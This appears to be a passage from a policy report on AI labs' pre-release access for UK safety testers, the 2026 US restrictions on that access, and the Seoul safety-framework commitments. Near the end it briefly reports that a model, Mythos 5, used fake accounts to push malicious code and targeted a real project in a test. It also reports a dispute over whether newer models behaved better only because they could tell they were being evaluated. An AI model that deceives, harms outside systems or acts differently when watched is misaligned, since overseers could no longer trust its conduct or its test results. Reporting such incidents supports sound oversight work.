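The entry for Gemini 3 comes from a question to ministers in January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The questioner assumed that Google had given access to the model and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to answer, saying that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it has received.

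That refusal makes it impossible to be certain which models AISI did not test after 2024. None of the posts on AISI's list up to October 2026 mentions a model from xAI, Meta, Amazon, Mistral or Inflection, all of which took part in the Bletchley session. The institute may have tested some of these companies' models without saying so, as it did for a time with Gemini Ultra. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all let the public know about British tests, and it is hard to see why the others would hide them.

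Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI promised Britain "early or priority access" in 2023. Google DeepMind kept its promise with Gemini Ultra and Gemini 3, but may not have with Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on when Britain got access. Anthropic partly kept its promise, because it released Claude 3 before giving AISI a chance to test it but cooperated from the next generation onwards. OpenAI also partly kept its promise, because it had given no access before release by April 2024, and o1 is the first unreleased OpenAI model that Britain is known to have tested.

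The other companies had agreed only to the Bletchley text. Microsoft partly kept to it, through a partnership formed two and a half years later. Whether Meta, xAI, Amazon, Mistral and Inflection kept to it cannot be checked. Of these, Meta comes closest to "not kept" because it publicly objected to the idea, but it was objecting to Sunak's version.

### Fixes that the companies credit to testing

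The best evidence that testing changed anything dates from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic published, on the same day, accounts of their work with the British and American testers. OpenAI said that testers had attacked its safeguards against biological misuse and tested the security of whole products, and that quick exchanges with them let it fix flaws as they were reported. CyberScoop wrote that the government researchers had found "an array of previously undiscovered vulnerabilities and attack techniques". Anthropic wrote that the governments' feedback helped it improve its security measures.

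The one figure comes from LLMBase's summary of OpenAI's account, which says AISI produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports between May and August 2025. The reports led OpenAI to make engineering fixes, enforce its usage policies better and train its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, on specific weaknesses. The testers could then attack the strengthened version, so the work went in rounds, and some of it took place before release.

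It is harder to say how much of this is due to Britain. NIST attributed the improvements to research that the US testing centre completed "in partnership with" AISI. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* makes the more modest claim that AISI's specialists work with developers to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. The biological work at OpenAI is the clearest British contribution, since LLMBase attributes those reports to AISI alone.

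The labs might have found some of these flaws without government help. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before its release, and any large lab has its own staff for this. But Anthropic singled out skills that governments have and companies mostly lack, including intelligence analysis and knowledge of how attackers operate. It had no obvious need to flatter AISI, though both companies had an interest in appearing cooperative. They also chose which findings to publish, so their accounts probably leave out any they disputed or failed to fix.

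### No release is known to have been stopped

No company is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a model because of a British finding. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published in May 2024, argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems are safe. If testers never oppose a release, a lab can advertise their involvement without changing what it releases.

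The companies' own accounts show that AISI's findings changed a product's safeguards, which is useful even if the release date stays the same. A lab that fixes a flaw in the last weeks before a launch has no reason to cancel the launch. Outsiders might not hear about a delay, because the company would have little incentive to explain it and AISI seldom publishes what companies do with its results. At least one test gave no cause to stop a release, since two of TIME's sources said that the test of Gemini Ultra had found no significant new risks.

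But nothing in those accounts suggests that a British result ever put a release in doubt. GPT-6 Astra is the most telling case, since it was the most dangerous model OpenAI had released. OpenAI went ahead with the release, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says it "significantly strengthened" its protections because Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks under the company's own Preparedness Framework.

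AISI has never claimed a veto. On a page for job applicants, it says that access lets it "support" companies' safety-related decisions. Ministers have claimed more. In December 2025 Narayan told Computer Weekly that the government worked with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used". The evidence from OpenAI supports his claim for some flaws, but AISI depends on the labs' goodwill to get the rest fixed. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

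## The loss and return of British access to new models in autumn 2026

The US government can stop a lab from sharing a model with AISI even when the lab is willing. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In September Anthropic released an updated model, Mythos 5.1, without letting AISI test it, and Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from British testers. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. AISI has tested other new models since then, but there is no public evidence that it received Mythos 5.1.

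The June order and the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 are on the public record, while the accounts of the White House's request and its reversal come from press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's public statement |
| 30 June | The department lifts the order | Anthropic's public update |
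| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without British testing | Letter from AISI's director to a parliamentary committee |
| By 3 September | AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI releases it | The same letter, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson |
| Unknown; reported on 24 September | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI | Unnamed sources speaking to Politico |
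| Unknown; reported on 11 October | The White House drops the request | A report in The Telegraph |
| 12 October | AISI is evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister |

### The export order of June

A US executive order of 2 June had already called on companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the US government would see these models before any other "trusted partner", and that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

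Ten days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In response, it switched both models off for all customers. Anthropic's system card describes them as two forms of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners.

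The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find.

In the weeks before the launch, AISI had helped the US government and private testers attack Fable 5's safeguards. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, 2026). AISI still had no special standing under the directive, whose wording covered British testers like any other foreigners. Chatham House counted safety institutes outside the United States among those affected by the restrictions.

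Access returned in stages. On 26 June Anthropic announced that the US government had allowed it to release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the directive four days later, and Fable 5 was on sale worldwide by 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic worked with the government to add others. Kumari nevertheless reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI was testing the model in July. If the directive cut AISI off, the institute regained access within seven weeks, though it is unclear who approved its access.

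### The exclusion from Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Mythos models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to AISI before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the story but warned that TNW had not verified it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) attributed the account of concern inside Whitehall and AISI to people familiar with the matter, whom the newspaper did not name.

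In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to the model, Mint reported. According to The Indian Express, AISI also wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access.

De Zoete was probably replying to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had been asking to meet AISI since July, and he wanted an answer by 15 September. Byrne did not mention Mythos 5.1, so that week's press reports may have led de Zoete to address it.

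Mint quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", which is consistent with the letter. The European Union was in the same position. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first signalled that it would, but that a European Commission spokesperson confirmed it would not get Mythos 5.1.

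This was the first time since mid-2024 that a lab had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and it came after two years of regular cooperation. The Financial Times described it as the first such case, but Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March 2024 without giving AISI time to test it.

AISI could not easily use Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on the same day, as a substitute. If the 5.1 models follow the pattern of their predecessors, Fable 5.1 has safeguards that block the dangerous work AISI would want to measure.

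Anthropic's reason for withholding the model is less clear. Mint linked the decision to the White House request, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated that the request led to it. If so, the request must have come by 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico reported it. But Anthropic had reasons to be cautious even without a request. In June the Commerce Department had shown that it could take the company's newest models off the market within hours. Earlier in the year the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the company was fighting in court. RUSI argued that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse voluntary access.

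Anthropic still agreed to some outside scrutiny. On 9 September it promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### The White House request and the test of GPT-6 Astra

Politico reported on 24 September that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. An unnamed senior US official said that Washington wanted to review models and secure American systems before companies shared the models with US partners. "They're American companies," the official said, "and this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out."

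As reported, this was a request to wait, not a permanent ban. That would fit the June executive order, which also put the US government first. It could also fit the case of GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before its release on 3 September. De Zoete mentioned that test in his letter, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed it to IT Pro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). US officials may have finished their own review of Astra in time for OpenAI to share it with AISI before launch, or OpenAI may have received the request only after sharing the model. No public evidence settles the matter.

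The Astra test rules out a complete loss of access in early September. De Zoete wrote that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which need not include every important model.

After Politico's report there was some confusion about which models the request affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. By then AISI could use the public versions as a customer, so it stood to lose only early access and versions with fewer safeguards. Neither company had answered Kelly's questions when he published. Whether AISI tested these three models before launch cannot be checked.

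Even a short wait could prevent AISI from testing a model before release. If the American review took the full 30 days that the executive order asks for and the company launched the model as soon as it ended, AISI would have no time to test it, although nobody had refused it access. British officials cannot know how often this might happen, because the threshold for the American preview is classified. Semafor reported that organisations on the American left and right had jointly asked the administration to publish its AI security framework.

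### The reversal, and what "17 days" measures

According to LBC, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that lobbying by Narayan had led to the reversal. The next day Narayan said that AISI scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This is the best official evidence that access had returned, but it doesn't show that the White House had dropped its request. Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, while Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan named no model from either company.

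Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely. When asked, Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models as a result of "the conversations we've had", which suggests there had been a problem to discuss. He also warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

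Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's, and we can't tell from those dates when AISI lost or regained access. For Mythos 5.1, 40 days passed between the model's release and the reported reversal, and the loss began earlier, in the weeks before launch when AISI would normally have been testing.

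That gap may never have closed, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) hints that it did. It reports that AISI and Anthropic, in their reviews of the July incident, disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they could tell they were being evaluated. Those models may have included Mythos 5.1, but XenoSpectrum's summary does not name them. Even if they did, a check on that behaviour, published on 23 October, would not replace a full test before release.

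AISI's latest published results, from 1 December, also leave the question open. They cover GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, the first models to complete "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. AISI ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop models from helping with attacks. This almost certainly required OpenAI's cooperation, which suggests that OpenAI, at least, was still working closely with AISI after the autumn dispute. It is unclear whether AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. AISI plans to run the test on other companies' models, so an Anthropic model may still appear in the results.

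### When a lab's own government objects

In 2023 Anthropic promised Britain "early or priority access". The promise made no exception for pressure from Washington, so it counts as not kept for Mythos 5.1. The overall verdict on Anthropic remains "partly kept" because it gave AISI both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release.

When Britain lost access, it had no legal claim against Anthropic, and the reported remedy was for a minister to lobby the White House. This seems to have worked within weeks, which is a point in favour of the voluntary arrangement. But it was a favour that the next administration official could withdraw. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the exclusion "just the start of what is to come", and thought any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years was "unserious".

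Others thought safety would suffer as well as British influence. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the US testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent head. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. It isn't clear whether it would carry out the reviews that Washington wanted to finish first. If it did, AISI, which is better funded and publishes some of its results, would have to wait for the US centre to finish.

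Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving AISI the power to compel access would take legislation, and Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law would have helped more against September's request than against June's export order. Britain could bar a company from selling an untested model to British customers, but it could not make an American company disobey an American export order. A lab subject to both would have to withdraw the model from Britain, as Anthropic did in June without such a law. If the lab faced only a request, its legal duty to Britain would give it a reason to refuse. RUSI similarly argues for shared standards on access, which it thinks would make it easier for labs to resist political pressure.

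Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They suggest that it use Inspect, its free evaluation software, to support British testing firms, and that it do more research on verifying AI systems. Britain could do both without Washington's permission, but it would not learn from them what an unreleased American model can do.

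## The Seoul commitments: which companies published a safety framework, and when

In the Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris the following February. Anyone can check whether they did, whereas AISI's tests take place out of public view. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 of them, including all five frontier labs, published a framework. Three of the 12 frameworks are older than the commitments, six came out between 3 and 10 February 2025, and no signatory is known to have published a first framework since March 2025.

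### What the companies agreed to do

The commitments consist of an introduction and eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA reproduces. The deadline is in the introduction, where the companies undertake to show that they handle frontier models responsibly "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks". The Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), so the original signatories had almost nine months. The eight paragraphs set out what each company will do:

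- Assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work.
- Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It must also monitor how close its models are to these thresholds.
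- Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks below the thresholds, including security for the weights of unreleased models.
- Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that level. If no safeguards can achieve this, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
- Keep investing in its ability to do all of this.
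- Assign staff, responsibilities and enough resources to the work.
- Report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments, and share more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as its home government.
- Explain how outsiders, "if at all", help to assess its risks, its framework and whether it follows that framework.

Because the final promise includes the words "if at all", a company could keep it by stating that outsiders play no part. Some companies chose to go further. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks.

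Companies can also base their thresholds on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. The text does not list the severe risks that a framework must cover or assign anyone to judge whether a framework is good enough. Most of the public record of who complied therefore comes from non-profit organisations.

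### The 20 signatories

The most widely used record is *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals. In December 2025 it named 12 companies with a published framework and six without one, and described IBM and Samsung separately. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has more recent information on seven signatories, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework.

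The verdicts in this table cover one promise only, which was to publish a framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit.

| Company | Home country | First framework | Date of first version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Kept |
| OpenAI | United States | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Kept |
| Google | United States | Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | 17 May 2024 | Kept |
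| Magic (signed February 2025) | United States | AGI Readiness Policy | Mid-2024 | Kept |
| Naver | South Korea | AI Safety Framework | Mid-2024 | Kept |
| Meta | United States | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Kept |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | Kept |
| Cohere | Canada | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 7 February 2025 | Partly kept |
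| Microsoft | United States | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | Kept |
| Amazon | United States | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 10 February 2025 | Kept |
| xAI | United States | Risk Management Framework | 10 February 2025, as a draft | Partly kept |
| Nvidia (signed February 2025) | United States | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By late March 2025 | Partly kept |
| Samsung | South Korea | On-device AI Safety Framework only | Undated | Partly kept |
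| IBM | United States | None; summary of existing practices | – | Not kept |
| Inflection | United States | None | – | Not kept |
| Mistral | France | None | – | Not kept |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None | – | Not kept |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | None | – | Not kept |
| MiniMax (signed February 2025) | China | None | – | Not kept |
| 01.AI (signed February 2025) | China | None | – | Not kept |

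Nine companies kept the promise, four partly kept it and seven did not. For companies outside the seven in the Future of Life Institute's index, the "none" entries come from METR's December 2025 list, so one of them could have published a framework in 2026 that neither source shows.

Several of the frameworks have since changed. The November 2026 copy of METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's framework at version 3.4, and Meta has issued a second version of its own under a new title, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

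### Before, near and after the deadline

Three labs published safety frameworks before the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its framework eight months before the announcement and OpenAI five months before. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024, only four days before, and presumably knew by then what Google was about to sign. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes the commitments as inspired by these three frameworks.

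Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American start-up that builds models for writing software, followed with frameworks in mid-2024. Magic published its policy months before it joined the signatories. Counting Magic, four of the 12 companies already had a framework when they signed.

Then, for months, no signatory published a framework until the week before the summit. Meta published on 3 February 2025, G42, Cohere and Microsoft followed within five days, and Amazon and xAI published on the opening day. Because six companies published in eight days, the deadline almost certainly affected the timing. xAI published only a draft, which it finalised later that year. A draft shows outsiders what a company has in mind but doesn't commit it to much, so xAI's verdict is "partly kept".

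Nvidia was the only company to publish its first framework after the summit. An older copy of METR's list shows 11 published frameworks and places Nvidia among the companies without one, while the comparison METR (2025) published that March includes Nvidia. The commitments gave late joiners no extra time, but Nvidia had joined only on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, so a delay of about six weeks at most is hard to fault.

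MiniMax and 01.AI joined on the same day as Nvidia, so they too had an unrealistic deadline, but neither had published a framework by December 2025, ten months later. METR counted the same 12 companies in December as it had in March. Apart from Nvidia, the companies that missed the deadline seem to have dropped the promise, or never to have planned on keeping it, rather than just being slow.

### Home countries

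Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. Those three were Cohere, the only Canadian signatory, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Samsung, also of South Korea, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi, did not publish a framework of the promised kind. Mistral, the only French signatory, and all three Chinese companies published no framework.

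This pattern may have less to do with nationality than with how close a company is to the frontier. All five frontier labs are American, and all five published a framework. The two American companies that did not, IBM and Inflection, do not compete with them to build the most capable models. But Naver, G42 and Cohere are also some way behind the leaders, and they did publish. There are too few companies outside the United States to separate the two explanations.

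Whether a company's own government sponsored the commitments does not seem to have made much difference either. Only one of the two South Korean signatories published a framework on severe risks.

The result is clearest for the three Chinese signatories, none of which has published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The UK government highlighted the signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates when it announced the commitments. China did not sign the declaration that governments issued in Seoul, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, so Zhipu, one of the three, signed up without its home government.

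Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese system in which providers of public chatbots must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. These rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security failures, not catastrophes. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A Chinese company could reasonably regard these commitments as the ones that matter to its regulator.

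Safety frameworks with thresholds are also familiar in China. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit that never signed the Seoul commitments, published one with the social enterprise Concordia AI. Its "yellow lines" call for extra precautions, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. Its makers offered it as a model for other developers, so Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI could have adapted it.

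Mistral is harder to explain, since it is subject to the EU's AI Act and has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that follow the code's safety provisions must set up a safety and security framework before putting their most powerful models on the market. A draft of the code had them make this framework available to the EU's AI Office, which is not the same as publishing it. Mistral may therefore have a framework that only regulators have seen, or may consider its models not powerful enough for the duty to apply. Neither would satisfy the Seoul commitment to publish a framework.

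Mistral has not publicly explained the missing framework, but it responded when the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies in July 2026. Mistral said the ranking suited closed models and penalised open-weight ones, according to *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, an AFP report carried by La Gazette France. It argued that customers who download a model decide how to deploy it and can build the safety controls they need.

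That argument has some force against a ranking that gives credit for monitoring users, because the developer of a downloaded model can't monitor them. It is a much weaker excuse for not publishing a framework. The Seoul commitments make no exception for open-weight models, and Meta, which was known for releasing them, met the deadline. Developers of these models also have more reason than others to decide in advance which abilities would make a release too dangerous, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

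In November 2026 Mistral signed another pledge, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, along with Canada and five other countries. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and disclose their frontier models' capabilities, limitations and risks. Google and Meta, which had both published frameworks under the Seoul commitments, did not sign.

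### Does any safety document count?

According to METR, IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance practices but no framework for managing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other product instead of in a data centre.

IBM's summary of how it already governs its AI may be useful to the public, but it does not fulfill the commitment, which concerned severe risks. The thresholds and the duty to stop make no sense without those risks. Samsung is a closer case. It published a safety framework, and METR's brief description does not show that the framework ignores severe risks. But models small enough to run on a phone are far less capable than the frontier models that the commitments cover, so "partly kept" is probably a generous rating for Samsung.

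Both companies, like Inflection, Mistral and others, could argue that their models are too far behind the leaders for the commitments to apply. If so, several companies accepted credit in May 2024 for a promise that required nothing of them. A company in this position could have met most of the commitments' terms with little effort by publishing a page that stated which abilities it would treat as dangerous and explained why its models were far from having them.

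The same question arises for some of the 12 frameworks that METR does count. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) singles out Cohere and Nvidia for emphasising the risks of particular uses over catastrophic risks. Nvidia's framework still covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

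These are real harms, and they may be the most likely ones for a company that sells AI to businesses. The Seoul text never defines "severe", so Cohere could argue that they qualify. But it is hard to see a company abandoning a model entirely over insecure code. Cohere published on time, but METR found that its framework had no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment, which were the central part of what Cohere had promised.

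In METR's comparison, six of the 12 frameworks contained capability thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions for halting deployment but not development, while Magic and Nvidia had conditions for halting development but not deployment. These gaps matter because the companies had agreed to halt both if necessary. Naver's framework also lacks the capability thresholds METR looked for, but the Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, so this is not a breach in itself.

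The table rates Naver, Magic and Amazon as "kept" because they published documents about severe risks on time. If a framework must contain every element in the text of the commitments, these three would move to "partly kept", leaving six companies in the top category.

### Why the counts differ

Counts of the companies that complied range from six to 12, mostly because trackers counted different things at different times.

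| Tracker | Date | Companies covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | 19 February 2025 | The original 16 | 6 met every part of the promise |
| METR, older list | Early 2025 | All 20 | 11 had published a framework |
| METR, later list | December 2025 | All 20 | 12 had published, 6 had not, 2 described separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | June 2026 | All 20 | 8 had not honoured the commitment |
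| Future of Life Institute | Evidence to 3 June 2026 | 7 signatories | 5 had published, 2 had not |

METR's last count and the count by Zhang and colleagues agree on the facts. But Zhang and colleagues, who draw on METR's list, treat IBM and Samsung as failures, which raises the number of failures from six to eight.

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, applied a stricter test when it graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the summit opened. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published frameworks by then. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The press release does not name the six, but METR's records show no framework on severe risks for exactly six of the original signatories, so they are probably the same companies. If so, the other four of the ten had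 published frameworks that the Midas Project considered incomplete.

The Midas Project's standard is closer to the text of the commitments, because the companies promised more than a document labelled a safety framework, but it depends more on the graders' judgement. METR's standard is easier for others to apply and get the same results, but it treats xAI's draft and Cohere's list of business risks the same as Anthropic's detailed policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the same 12 frameworks, concluded that their commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them.

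The Future of Life Institute also recorded the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. For Anthropic, at least, that description came from the company's own answer to a survey, so it is not independent evidence that the company kept its promise.

The number 12 also has fewer independent sources than it appears to, because *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* and Zhang and colleagues both cite METR for it. This is not a serious weakness for the companies on the list, since their frameworks are public. It matters more for those said to have published nothing, because if METR overlooked a document, perhaps one in Chinese or on an obscure company page, the later counts would miss it too.

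## What the published frameworks promise and how companies later changed them

A safety framework is useful to outsiders if it shows when a model has become too dangerous and what the company must then do. The five frontier labs' frameworks do poorly at showing when a model is too dangerous, because most thresholds depend on the company's own judgement. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also given themselves more freedom to consider what rivals do when deciding how to respond, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were not ready. But thresholds have sometimes changed what a company did, most clearly in August 2026, when OpenAI held back work on GPT-6 Astra.

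### Could an outsider tell that a model had crossed a threshold?

Most of the thresholds depend on how much a model helps someone trying to do harm. Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026 set one at a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is "meaningful" help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is help that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. Under these wordings, which METR collected in December 2025, two careful testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model had reached a threshold.

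OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is more exact. A model reaches it by producing leaps as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Someone with OpenAI's training records could check that, but nobody outside the company has them. xAI wants to prevent weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism from causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which anyone could measure, but only after an attack.

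Meta describes specific scenarios, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected company network, and sets its critical threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" one of them. Because of the word "uniquely", Meta could argue that its own model was below the threshold if a rival had already released a model that could do the same.

In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that even a company with full access to its models may be unable to tell whether they have reached its preset levels, which had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models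 were available.

### Do the companies bind themselves to stop?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, compared how the frameworks of 12 companies implemented the Seoul promise to halt work on models whose risks the companies could not contain. No company scored above 50% on this promise. The table shows the five frontier labs' positions in the framework versions the study covered. For Anthropic, that is the version before the February 2026 rewrite.

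| Lab | What it would do | What weakens the promise | Score for the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models; withdraw a released model as a last resort | Could lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same abilities without them | 50% |
| OpenAI | Halt further development at the Critical level | No promise to withdraw a model already released | 50% |
| Meta | Stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" an attack | 50% |
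| xAI | "May temporarily fully shut down" a system | Optional, and only for "material and unjustifiable" risks | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Has conditions for halting, according to METR | Can weigh its risks against those of competitors' models | 25% or less |

The equal scores hide a large difference, because Meta wrote that it "will" stop and xAI that it "may".

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership decides and can accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

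### Two sets of scores

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. Each criterion gets one of seven marks, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" gets a lower mark than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

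The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, so a better benchmark may be 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Companies scored lowest on analysis, which includes thresholds. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and none scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them.

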